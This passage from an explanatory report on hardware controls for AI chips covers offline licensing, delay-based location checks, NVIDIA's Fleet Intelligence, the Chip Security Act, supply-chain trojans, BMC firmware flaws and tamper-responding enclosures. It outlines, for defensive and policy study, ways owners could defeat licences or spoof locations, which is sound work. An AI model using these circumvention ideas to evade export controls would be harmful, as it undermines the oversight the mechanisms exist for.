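Restarts make this worse because the chip loses any unused allowance when the power goes off, so every start uses up a licence and a fuse. An operator who restarts a server every ten days would run out of fuses after 640 days, however large each licence was. Saving the unused allowance would require secure memory that the chip can rewrite.

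Longer licences also let a chip run for longer after the regulator decides to stop it, and with 28.5-day licences this could be almost a month. But they reduce the harm from a short outage at the regulator. If expiry dates were spread evenly and owners had no spare licences, a week's outage would stop about a quarter of the chips. One spare licence per chip would prevent that, but it would also let an owner run a chip for up to 57 days after the regulator refused to renew its licence.

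### Ways around the limit

The most obvious attack is to reuse a licence by restoring an old copy of the chip's records. A fuse counter prevents this. It would also withstand an attacker who could write locked fuses, as Kate did on the GA100, because burning more of these fuses only uses up more licences. Stopping a fuse from burning would help the attacker more, so the chip should check that the fuse has burned before it adds the allowance.

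A chip without suitable memory could instead create a nonce each time it starts and send it to the regulator to be signed. The chip would not need to keep a record, but it would have to contact the regulator after every restart.

An owner can't use one licence on thousands of chips if each chip has an identity that the owner can't change. Fuses are a natural place to store this identity, but they need care because of Kate's attack. If every valid identity has the same number of burned bits, burning another bit always produces an invalid one.

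An owner may also tamper with the meter. If they halve the speed of the clock that the meter counts, without slowing the arithmetic, a 28.5-day licence lasts 57 days. Petrie recommends comparing several readings and discarding the remaining allowance if they disagree. An honest owner could then lose up to a month of use because of a false alarm. The firmware also has to compare the meter with the allowance often, and Petrie suggests tying that check to operations the chip can't avoid.

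Owners could stockpile licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Twelve unused 28.5-day licences would keep a chip running for 342 days. Before issuing more licences, the regulator can require a signed report that the chip has used its earlier ones.

Anyone who steals the regulator's private key can write unlimited licences. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two out of three. If each key had an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen, the chance of at least two being stolen would be about 0.7 per cent. But someone with the manufacturer's key could get around this protection by signing firmware that contains different regulators' keys or has no licence check.

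### What firmware alone can do

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six months, and that existing chips, probably including the H100, could receive the feature within a year. Petrie judged that firmware alone is "not fully secure" but could make workarounds unreliable or very expensive. Petrie therefore treated the firmware approach as a stopgap until manufacturers could build a stronger version into new chips, which was expected to take two to four years.

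That seems reasonable for physical attacks, which an attacker has to repeat on every chip, but optimistic for firmware flaws. Petrie compared licensing favourably with NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining, since a licence check doesn't have to tell different kinds of computation apart. But one of NVIDIA's own drivers removed that limit, and Pry's attack relied on a flaw in signed firmware. A similar mistake in a licence check could unlock every chip that still accepts the flawed version.

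### Thousands of checks on one chip

Petrie's 2025 proposal builds thousands of copies of the licence check into the chip's silicon. Each copy, called a security block, creates its own nonce and accepts only a licence signed for that nonce. It also controls a small but necessary part of the chip, such as a switch that sends data left or right. The block's allowance of operations is zero when the power comes on and falls with each operation. If it reaches zero, that part of the chip stops working.

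An attacker then has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Suppose they can bypass one block safely 99.9 per cent of the time. Bypassing 5,000 would succeed on about

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 per cent

of chips. The circuits on recent accelerators are also smaller than most of the ion-beam tools used to edit chips can resolve.

The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each needs 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. But they would complicate the chip's physical design, and a fault in one could stop legitimate use. If one block in a million failed, about 1 per cent of chips would have at least one bad block. The nonces also have to leave the data centre, which may worry operators who keep their machines offline. Petrie estimates their total size at roughly 10 kilobytes, but 10,000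 nonces of 128 bits take 160 kilobytes.

The paper describes no prototype. The calculation above assumes that the blocks fail independently, but a mistake in the signature circuit would be present in every copy. A voltage disturbance could also reach many blocks through a shared power supply, although Petrie proposes random timing and fault detectors to make that harder. Someone would also have to check that no useful path through the chip bypasses the blocks.

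To guard against shared mistakes, Petrie proposes mixing several designs, including one with no cryptography. Each block of that kind holds 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must supply 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years, an eavesdropper might know half the secret. Petrie calculates that guessing the rest of a licence would take 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one a second. This overestimates the work if the attacker can get a new nonce for each guess, because some nonces will select mostly bits the attacker already knows. The average chance of success is then (3/4)⁵⁰, so an attack would take about 1.8 million attempts, or three to six weeks depending on the delays. A larger secret would fix this, but the example shows why the variants need outside review too.

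### Working out where a chip is

A location report is less intrusive than a licence because it leaves the chip running. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers often send them through a third country. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most discussed method of finding smuggled chips. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the chip takes to return a signed answer that proves its identity.

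Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick answer puts a limit on the distance. If t is the delay for the round trip and v the speed of the signal, then the distance d satisfies

d ≤ v × t / 2.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the round trip between a landmark and the chip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is therefore within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. An owner might have a faster connection, such as a radio link, so a cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives a limit of 1,500 kilometres. If the landmark is in Singapore, that still rules out Sanya, on the southern coast of China's Hainan island, nearly 2,000 kilometres away.

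The real distance is usually much shorter than the limit because cables take indirect routes, busy networks delay messages, and the chip needs time to sign. The verifier can subtract the signing time only if it knows the chip can never sign faster. Several landmarks give a better estimate, because the chip must be inside all of their circles.

An owner can add delay but can't remove it, as an opinion article in the Washington Examiner points out. Delaying the reply only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which should itself raise suspicion. The landmark's message must contain a nonce, or the owner could send the reply before the message arrived and make the chip look closer. Someone who extracted the chip's signing key could also put the key in an ordinary computer near the landmark and ship the chip anywhere.

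A chip's location also does not show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in Malaysia over the internet without moving any hardware.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already sells a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can report a chip's location. NVIDIA (2026) made it generally available in May. The tool is mainly meant to help customers find overheating, faulty or idle chips. A program on the customer's servers, whose source code NVIDIA has published, collects data about each GPU and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud service. Before the release, an NVIDIA official described estimating location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

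Participation was voluntary at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought this made the tool a poor defence against smuggling, since operators could decline. That began to change in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use the tool, according to a statement quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*. These companies, which specialise in renting out AI chips, are to use it to prove the identity and location of their hardware in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency.

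NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos* (2026) notes that the company has not said when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers or what happens to a provider that refuses.

How well the tool works against a dishonest owner depends on what the GPU signs. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of a report in The Register, describes the operating data and network delay as signed with a certificate built into the chip. But NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide limits signed reports in this tool to Blackwell and newer GPUs, so on the older H100 the location report depends on software the owner controls. Even on Blackwell, a signature would prove little about the delay if the owner's server measured it and passed the number to the GPU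 to sign. NVIDIA hasn't explained exactly how it will check location in an audit.

The tool could still help in cases like the 2,400 chips smuggled through Malaysia. Once the chips left, their reports would stop or become harder to fake. An inspector would know something was wrong, but not where the chips had gone.

### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers want to make such checks compulsory. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in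 the final version. The act was then likely to become law, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists inspections, sworn statements and signals from the chip as acceptable methods. These methods differ greatly in strength, because a smuggler can easily sign a false statement. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that delay measurements were more cost-effective than inspections and recommended combining them with a few visits.

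In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing. NVIDIA did not comment on his account. Its November announcement makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible, but doesn't show that a determined owner couldn't defeat it.

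The act wouldn't give anyone a way to disable a diverted chip. In 2025, Foster told Reuters that he also planned to stop unlicensed chips from starting. He now intends to propose a licence requirement in a separate bill in 2027, which would put something like Petrie's design before Congress.

### The dispute over kill switches and backdoors

NVIDIA opposes any mechanism for disabling its chips. China's internet regulators summoned the company in 2025 over its H20 chip. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulators cited unnamed American experts who claimed that NVIDIA could already track its chips and disable them remotely. Soon afterwards, in August, NVIDIA said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and argued that such features would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

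Supporters of location checks answer that a mechanism the owner can inspect differs from a hidden one. Fleet Intelligence fits that description reasonably well. Customers install it themselves and can read its code, and it can't switch off a GPU. A manufacturer could be equally open about a licence system by publishing the rules that make a chip halt and letting outside researchers test them. Offline Licensing also needs no channel for remote commands, since the chip stops when its licence runs out. Much of NVIDIA's argument about hackers concerns secret access, so it applies less strongly to a system like this.

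Openness doesn't settle who should be able to stop the chips. A foreign hospital or government that depends on them could understand the mechanism perfectly and still object that another country can withhold its licences. An attacker who stole the regulator's key could unlock the chips, and Petrie (2025) recognises that destroying every copy of the key would eventually disable them all. Backup keys in several places reduce the second risk, and requiring several countries to sign would stop any one of them from issuing licences alone. But if every country must sign, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing. Requiring only two signatures out of three avoids that, which is a good reason to prefer it.

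### Testing a limit on the owner

A tester should try to break a licence system on spare production units, with full control of the host:

- Offer the chip a used licence, another chip's licence, one with an altered allowance and one signed with the wrong key. It should reject all four.
- Save any rewritable memory, use a licence, restore the memory and offer the licence again. The tester should also prevent the chip from recording a licence and confirm that it then refuses to compute.
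- Let the allowance run out during a long job. Every kind of computation should stop, including small programs that might avoid the usual checks.
- Slow one clock and see whether the chip detects the difference.

To test location reports, the tester should send an answer from a substitute computer, replay an earlier answer and alter the delay that the host software records. The verifier should reject the substitute's answer and the replayed one. If it accepts the altered delay, the owner can choose which location is reported.

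A regulator also has to look for chips that never report, by comparing the reports with the manufacturer's sales records and visiting a random sample of the chips' supposed locations. If 5 per cent of a large fleet is missing, checking 60 randomly chosen chips in person gives the regulator about a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one is missing.

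## Checking hardware before it is installed

Licences, location reports and attestation all rely on hardware that left the factory as designed. But an accelerator passes through several companies between the design office and the data centre, any of which could change it. A buyer should check a new server for changes before connecting it to anything, because at that point it holds no model weights and can't reach other machines.

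### From design to repair

Researchers have built many supply-chain attacks, but public evidence of real use exists for only a few. In the last column, "laboratory" means that researchers demonstrated the change and "field" means that records or official warnings show it happening in practice.

| Stage | What could change | Who could do it | Check that might find it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
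| Design | A hidden circuit | A designer, or the supplier of a ready-made circuit block | Independent review of the design | Laboratory |
| Fabrication | Swapped or added circuits | A foundry employee, or someone who intercepts the design file | Microscope images compared with the design file | Laboratory |
| Packaging | A substituted or extra piece of silicon | The packaging company | X-ray images; a test of the chip's identity key | Proposed by researchers |
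| Board assembly | An added chip, a replaced part or altered firmware | The board factory or its subcontractors | Comparison with a reference board | Laboratory; one prominent allegation is disputed |
| Server integration | Old, flawed or altered firmware | The server maker or its firmware suppliers | Firmware comparison | Field, for attacks on flawed firmware |
| Shipping | An implant or a tracking device | An intelligence agency, the police or a thief | Seals and internal inspection | Field, from leaked documents; anonymous sources for trackers |
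| Repair and resale | Firmware left by an earlier user, or a worn-out part | A repair firm or previous owner | Reinstallation and component certificates | Laboratory |

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) rates the danger of a hardware trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuits, on a scale from 0 to 10. The danger is 10 if the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator (who combines the design with circuit blocks from other companies) all collude. It falls to 8 if only the designer and integrator collude, and to 6 if only the manufacturer and integrator do, so a dishonest designer is a greater threat than a dishonest manufacturer. The scores rank the threats but don't measure how much worse one is than another.

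They reason that a designer knows the chip well enough to choose a trigger that tests will almost never set off, whereas a manufacturer has to add circuits that an inspector might notice. The claim about manufacturers is less convincing, because an attacker at the factory can also replace existing parts of a circuit without adding any.

Rekhi and colleagues also say that nobody can insert a trojan into a chip after packaging begins, but *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) lists packaging among the stages at risk. For an accelerator, it is safer to assume that packaging is a risk, because it involves assembling several pieces of silicon.

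### Finding a trojan in silicon

A trojan can stay inactive until it receives a rare combination of inputs, so ordinary testing may never reveal it. A laboratory can instead photograph the finished circuits and compare them with the design file. Puschner and colleagues tried this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) on four chips with different feature sizes. In six places on each chip, the logic cells differed from those in the design file. A logic cell is a ready-made group of transistors that does one simple operation.

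Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, repeated the search on the same images with a new method.

| Feature size | Swaps found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nanometres | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nanometres | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
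| 28 nanometres | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The 2023 method found 21 of the 24 swaps, and the new one found all 24. Dorschel and colleagues say their method reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but their figures show a reduction on only two. Someone has to examine the images for every false alarm, so 5,000 would be a serious burden.

Both methods use vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots under an electron microscope. Most types of cell have their own pattern of dots. To learn each pattern, Dorschel and colleagues lined up 50 examples of a cell type and kept the dots that most of them shared. If A and B are the sets of dots in two patterns, their similarity is

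J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two patterns with 12 matching dots and 4 unmatched ones therefore have a similarity of 12/16, or 0.75. The software raises an alarm when a cell in the image matches the pattern of another cell type better than that of the type named in the design file.

On the 28-nanometre chip, five pairs of cells with different functions, most of them opposites, had a similarity of 1. For example, an inverter, which swaps 0 and 1, can have exactly the same dots as a buffer, which passes the value on unchanged. No software can tell such a pair apart by their dots. Dorschel and colleagues found that swapping just two such cells in the design of a small open-source processor made its privilege check always succeed, so any program could read protected memory. They worked only with design files and did not manufacture the altered chip. This trojan would be exposed as soon as an ordinary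 program attempted a forbidden operation and succeeded. Hiding it behind a rare trigger would take many more swaps.

Designers can avoid the problem by not using cells that look like other cells. Excluding nine cell types from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by only 0.013 per cent and its power use by only 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. This precaution may matter more for accelerators, which have much smaller features. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink, though they examined only one 28-nanometre library.

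Designers can also arrange a chip's layout to leave less room for a trojan, but this doesn't remove the risk. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 designers in four teams tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some weakness the attackers could exploit.

### Why a buyer can't check every chip

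Checking whether a chip has the cells it should requires comparing a photograph of it with the design file. That file is among a chip company's most valuable secrets, so a buyer of accelerators normally can't make the comparison. The buyer could pay a laboratory to compare two chips with each other, but this would miss a trojan that is in both.

The comparison also destroys the chip, because the laboratory has to grind or etch away material to expose the transistors. X-rays can show some of the structure without damage, but Dorschel and colleagues explain that the sharpest X-ray methods need a particle accelerator and that other non-destructive methods can't show enough detail.

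Inspectors can therefore examine only a sample, and a foundry could respond by altering only part of a batch. This requires a second set of masks, the expensive stencils that print a chip's circuits, but *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* points out that the cost may be worthwhile for a valuable target. If a share f of the chips contains the trojan and inspectors destroy n randomly chosen chips, the chance that they miss it is

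(1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the chips are altered and the inspectors destroy 50, they have a 61 per cent chance of finding no altered chips. They would have to destroy 299 to reduce that chance to 5 per cent, even if the microscope revealed the trojan in every altered chip. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $9 million, which only a chip company or a government is likely to pay. Dorschel and colleagues recommend starting with cheaper measures, such as signing the design files sent to the foundry, restricting who can open them and logging every change.

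### Changes to circuit boards

Circuit boards are much easier to alter than chips. The parts an attacker has to change are a hundred to a million times larger, according to *SoK*, a review by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor from the 2025 USENIX Security conference. They studied more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and concluded that good design could have prevented most of them without special equipment for detecting changes.

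The recommended design treats each chip as safe and everything between chips as exposed. It extends secure boot, encryption and device authentication to the whole board, so an implant on a wire can't read secrets or change data without being detected, however small or well hidden it is. An attacker would have to tamper with a chip instead, which costs far more.

Harrison and colleagues sort the attacks by the protection that was missing:

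| Missing protection | Example |
|---|---|
| Checking stored firmware | Researchers replaced a voting machine's firmware with a chess program |
| Encrypting secrets outside chips | The first Xbox games console sent a start-up key across its board unencrypted |
| Confirming a component's identity | A security chip accepted false measurements because it didn't check which chip was sending them |
| Checking data as it enters a chip | An interposer supplied predictable values in place of random numbers |
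| Limiting untrusted components | A BMC gave administrator access to anything connected to its serial port |
| None: good design can't help | A few added parts made a fan stop after a period of use |

Microsoft's consoles show that implementation matters as much as design. A programming mistake made the first Xbox's check on its start-up code useless, and the replacement check used an unsuitable hash function. The Xbox 360 had a much better design, but attackers still found faults in its start-up checks and disc drive, which Microsoft corrected over several revisions. Harrison and colleagues knew of no successful board attack on the Xbox One when they wrote their review. That console treats signals from outside its main chip as untrusted.

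Fans, voltage regulators and simple switches can't run cryptographic checks, so a buyer has to rely on physical inspection or on electrical measurements that reveal a changed circuit. Tampering with fans is more worrying in AI servers than in most machines because AI servers produce so much heat.

### The disputed Supermicro implants

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek alleged in "The Big Hack" that Chinese agents had hidden spy chips on server motherboards made for the American company Supermicro. The chips were supposedly little bigger than a grain of rice and gave attackers access through the BMC. Bloomberg relied mainly on anonymous sources. Supermicro denied the report, as did Apple and Amazon, which the article named as victims. US and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt the denials, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware on the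 boards it tested. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

Harrison and colleagues consider the published details too thin to analyse the alleged implant. Harrison works for Bloomberg L.P., the parent company of the publication. They instead discuss researcher Trammell Hudson's demonstration that such an attack was possible. Hudson's device sat between a BMC and its firmware memory and changed some of the data as the BMC read it. An inspector who removed the memory chip and read its contents would have found nothing wrong. A BMC that verified its firmware's signature after loading it would have rejected the altered version, but typical BMCs at the time did not do this.

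Hudson's work makes the allegation technically plausible, but it isn't evidence that anyone put implants on Supermicro boards. A buyer can reasonably protect against this kind of attack without deciding whether Bloomberg was right.

### Interception in transit

There is better evidence for tampering during shipping. Leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Glenn Greenwald reported on in the Guardian in 2014, described how the agency intercepted network equipment on its way to customers, added implants, repackaged it and sent it on. A leaked NSA catalogue lists devices for this kind of tampering, including one that attaches to a server motherboard's debug port and installs malicious software.

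Harrison and colleagues found that ordinary precautions would stop most of the catalogue's attacks on digital systems. For example, closing the debug port defeats the device that attacks through it. But the catalogue also includes devices that transmit sound from the room or act as location beacons. These draw power from the machine without touching its data, so no cryptographic check can reveal them.

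Tracking devices in AI servers present the same difficulty. The Nation's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) carries an August 2025 Reuters report that US authorities had secretly placed trackers in selected shipments. Two people with direct knowledge described the practice, and five people in the server supply chain said they were aware of it. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with NVIDIA chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers.

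All these sources were anonymous, but another person reported seeing images and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers. Dell said it wasn't aware of any such government programme, NVIDIA said it didn't install secret trackers in its products, and Supermicro declined to comment. Nusca (2025), in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*, considers it equally likely that the companies knew and that they didn't. If they didn't, someone could put a foreign object inside a sealed server without its manufacturer's knowledge. The reported trackers were meant to catch smugglers, but a thief or a spy could use the same access.

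### Firmware bought from suppliers

Server makers often buy their BMC firmware from another company, so a single flaw can affect many brands. AMI sells a widely used one, MegaRAC. Eclypsium, the firm behind the DPU attack on a model's weights, lists AMD, Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the companies whose servers use it.

In March 2025, AMI disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC's Redfish interface, which is used to manage servers remotely. The flaw let an attacker get past the login. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) records AMI's severity score as 10 out of 10 and lists MegaRAC versions 12.0 to 12.6 among those affected. Someone who took over a BMC this way could control the server even while its main processor was switched off.

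On 25 June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for federal agencies to act. Eclypsium thinks this may have been the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. CISA did not identify the attackers or their victims, so there is no public evidence that the attacks targeted AI servers.

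AMI had released a fix on 11 March, 106 days before CISA's warning, but Network World reported that server makers were slow to adapt it and pass it on. A buyer could therefore have received a new server in May with genuine, correctly signed firmware that anyone able to reach the server's Redfish interface could exploit.

In September 2025, the security firm Binarly disclosed two flaws, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, in how Supermicro's BMCs checked new firmware. Part of an update file specified where the signed data was located, and an attacker could change that part so that the check missed malicious code. The attacker first needed administrator access to the BMC. One of the flaws bypassed a fix that Supermicro had released in January. Supermicro issued new firmware for the affected motherboards and said at the time that it knew of no attacks.

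Together, these flaws suggest how an intruder could take over a BMC and then make the change permanent, although they affected different firmware and nobody has reported an attack that combines them. In 2019, Eclypsium showed on rented cloud servers that malicious BMC firmware left by one customer can remain when the provider gives the machine to the next. Companies that buy used accelerators or get servers back from repair face the same risk.

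### An acceptance procedure

New servers should go into a locked area with a separate network that has no route to the data centre or the internet. The buyer can then work through six steps. The buyer compares the firmware before reinstalling it because reinstalling it would destroy the evidence of any change.

1. **Check the provenance records.** The buyer gets a list of serial numbers directly from the manufacturer and compares it with the servers, boards and accelerators that arrived. This can reveal a substituted machine or an unexplained stop on its journey. It misses a change that leaves the serial numbers alone, and forged paperwork is cheap. CNAS notes that someone can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars. Records for individual chips are still at an early stage. Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi (2026), in *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort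 at NIST*, list an industry project to trace chips from design to use as "Phase 0".

2. **Verify the component certificates.** Some manufacturers sign a list of the parts in each server before it leaves the factory. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, publishes a standard format for this called a platform certificate. The buyer checks the signature, then compares the list with the parts the server reports. A false part can copy a serial number, so each important component should also prove its identity by signing a nonce. This step misses parts that have no key, such as regulators and connectors, and anything someone added without removing a listed part. It also misses a substitution that happened before the factory made the list.

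3. **Compare the board with a reference unit.** An inspector opens the server and photographs both sides of each board. X-rays can show parts between the board's layers or underneath chips. The images should match those of a unit that the buyer has good reason to trust, preferably from a different seller and shipment. This is the best chance of finding a tracker or an added chip. It misses an implant that is also in the reference unit, and one that looks exactly like a legitimate part. Harrison and colleagues found little research on how subtle a board attack can be or how reliably inspection detects one, so a clean result is hard to express as a probability.

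4. **Compare the firmware.** The inspector reads each firmware memory with separate equipment, because a compromised BMC could give a false answer about its own contents. The hash of the code should match a value obtained directly from the manufacturer. Settings and logs vary between machines, so they need their own check. The inspector should also look up the version in a list of known flaws. Otherwise, a server with the flawed MegaRAC firmware would pass. This step misses implants like Hudson's, which change data after it leaves the memory, and firmware in chips that nobody can read from outside.

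5. **Reinstall from a trusted source.** The buyer downloads current firmware from the manufacturer, verifies the signature on a separate computer and writes it to every component, including any recovery copies. Where possible, the buyer should write to the memory directly, since malicious firmware can pretend to install an update. The buyer then replaces all passwords and keys, raises the minimum firmware versions and requests a fresh attestation report. This removes most altered firmware, even if the comparison missed it. It doesn't remove a physical implant, and it would install any malicious code that an attacker had slipped into the manufacturer's own release.

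6. **Keep mismatches in quarantine.** Staff should switch off a server that fails any step and keep it unchanged until someone explains the difference. They should also hold other machines from the same batch. This step misses whatever the earlier ones missed, and it works only if staff can't approve exceptions to get a late project running.

Harmless mismatches are likely to be common because manufacturers change suppliers during production. Suppose 30 of 1,000 new servers contain a different make of capacitor, and an attacker has tampered with one other server. The inspectors would have 31 mismatches to investigate, 30 of them harmless. If they get used to accepting "supplier change" as an explanation, they may accept it for the tampered server too. The manufacturer should confirm each change in writing, with the date and the affected serial numbers, and the inspectors should check that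 the part fits that description.

The whole procedure can take a long time for a large order. A buyer could run the electronic checks on every server and X-ray only a random sample, though, as with chip inspection, the sample could miss a small number of altered machines. Servers that return from repair should go through the same steps as new ones, since a technician may have replaced a board or connected equipment to one.

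A flaw in the original design, whether accidental or deliberate, passes all six steps. The serial numbers are right, the certificates are valid, the board matches the reference unit, and reinstalling the firmware restores the same flaw. The weakness that let Kate rewrite the GA100's fuses would have passed, as would the memory error in NVIDIA's signed start-up code. Finding such flaws takes independent experts with access to the design and source code, and a buyer with a large enough order can make that access a condition of the purchase. The contract can also require the manufacturer to report flaws promptly, supply fixes for the life of the hardware and replace chips whose flaws are in the silicon.

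## Detecting and resisting physical modification

A server's owner can open it the day after it passes its delivery checks and work on it for years. Signed reports may not reveal this work, as the TEE.fail attack showed. Physical protection has to either reveal that someone has opened the machine or destroy its secrets before anyone gets inside.

### Workshops that already rebuild boards

People already modify graphics cards commercially. By 2025, hardware news sites were reporting that workshops in China removed the GPUs from RTX 4090 cards, soldered them to new boards with room for more memory chips, and sold the cards with 48 gigabytes of memory instead of NVIDIA's 24. This was a more ambitious change than the work done on the 2023 assembly lines that O'Gara and colleagues mention.

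An H100 can't gain memory this way because its memory is inside the chip's package. But a workshop with these skills could perhaps move an accelerator to a board that lacks some of the original board's protection. On the H100 NVL, for example, the CEC that checks the firmware is a separate chip. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) mentions a defence for designs with a separate security processor, in which the manufacturer pairs the two chips cryptographically so that the accelerator can't operate without that particular processor.

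### Evidence, resistance and response

Tamper-evident protection, such as a seal that breaks, shows that someone has opened a device, but it works only if somebody inspects the device. Tamper-resistant protection, such as tough resin over the circuits, makes the device harder to open, so an attacker has to spend more labour on each chip and is more likely to break it. Tamper-responding protection detects the intrusion and responds automatically, usually by erasing keys.

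A seal can deter covert tampering but not open tampering, so Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking how someone has used a chip. To guarantee limits on future use, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can remove those limits.

### The FIPS 140-3 levels

FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, which are devices that store keys and use them to encrypt or sign data. It has four levels, and AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) summarises their physical requirements. The last column gives an example of what an attacker might still do.

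| Level | Main physical requirements | Remaining opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with a standard protective coating | Open the device without leaving a trace |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, and a covering that hides the internal workings | Take the keys before anyone inspects the device |
| 3 | A strong case that erases unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door, and resists probing through openings | Cut through a wall that has no sensor |
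| 4 | Detection and response over the whole case, with protection against fault injection and abnormal operating conditions | Defeat the sensors or the response |

The difference between Levels 3 and 4 matters a lot for an owner with unlimited time, who can break in somewhere other than the door. However, even Level 4 is meant to protect secrets and doesn't require the device to stop computing after an attack, so a certificate alone wouldn't show that a usage limit is secure.

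NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (FIPS 140-3, 2019) takes most of its detail from ISO/IEC 19790. The latest edition of that standard, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), keeps the four security levels. NIST warns that meeting FIPS 140-3 doesn't ensure that a particular module is secure. It describes the main goal of security design as making any attack cost more than the attacker could gain.

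Level 4 products exist, but they are not AI accelerators. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) covers the IBM 4770, a plug-in card that stores and uses keys inside a tamper-responding boundary. The company Private Machines claims to sell the first cloud-ready server certified at Level 4, according to HashiCorp's *Private Machines*. Petrie and colleagues describe both companies' devices as certified under FIPS 140-3, but the IBM certificate and the Private Machines claim refer to the older FIPS 140-2. The IBM certificate applies only to the hardware and firmware versions it lists, and it had a sunset date of 21 September 2026, so a buyer should check its current status.

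### Inside a tamper-responding enclosure

A typical enclosure works like this:

1. The manufacturer embeds a thin conductive track in the walls, folded back and forth to form a mesh.
2. A circuit inside the enclosure repeatedly measures the track's resistance or capacitance.
3. A drill that cuts or distorts the track changes the measurement.
4. If the measurement leaves its permitted range, the circuit erases the keys.

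A drill narrow enough to fit between the tracks might pass unnoticed, so closer spacing gives better protection. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers, abnormal voltages and rapid temperature changes. Designers can spread several sensors through the enclosure, each able to trigger the response, so that an attacker can't disable the whole system at one point.

Another method sends radio waves through the inside of the enclosure and measures the pattern received, which changes when a new object is present. In the prototype Petrie and colleagues cite, researchers had tested detection only with metal probes, so it's unclear how well the method would detect plastic or glass probes.

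The sensors need a battery to keep working when someone unplugs the server. If the battery also fails, the enclosure responds as it would to an attack. A battery inside the enclosure is harder to attack but can't be replaced without opening it. An external battery is easy to replace, but anyone who can disconnect both it and the main power can trigger that response.

### Making the enclosure part of the key

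The enclosure can also protect a key without a battery. No two meshes have exactly the same electrical properties, so the device can measure its own mesh each time it starts and calculate a key from the result. An object used this way is called a physically unclonable function (PUF). The device doesn't store the key while it is off, and an attacker who damages the mesh destroys the information needed to recreate the key.

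The measurements vary slightly with temperature and age, but a key has to come out exactly the same every time. A common solution uses an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings chosen to differ in so many places that a device can repair a few wrong bits. Let w be the string of bits measured at the factory and x a random string from the code. The device stores

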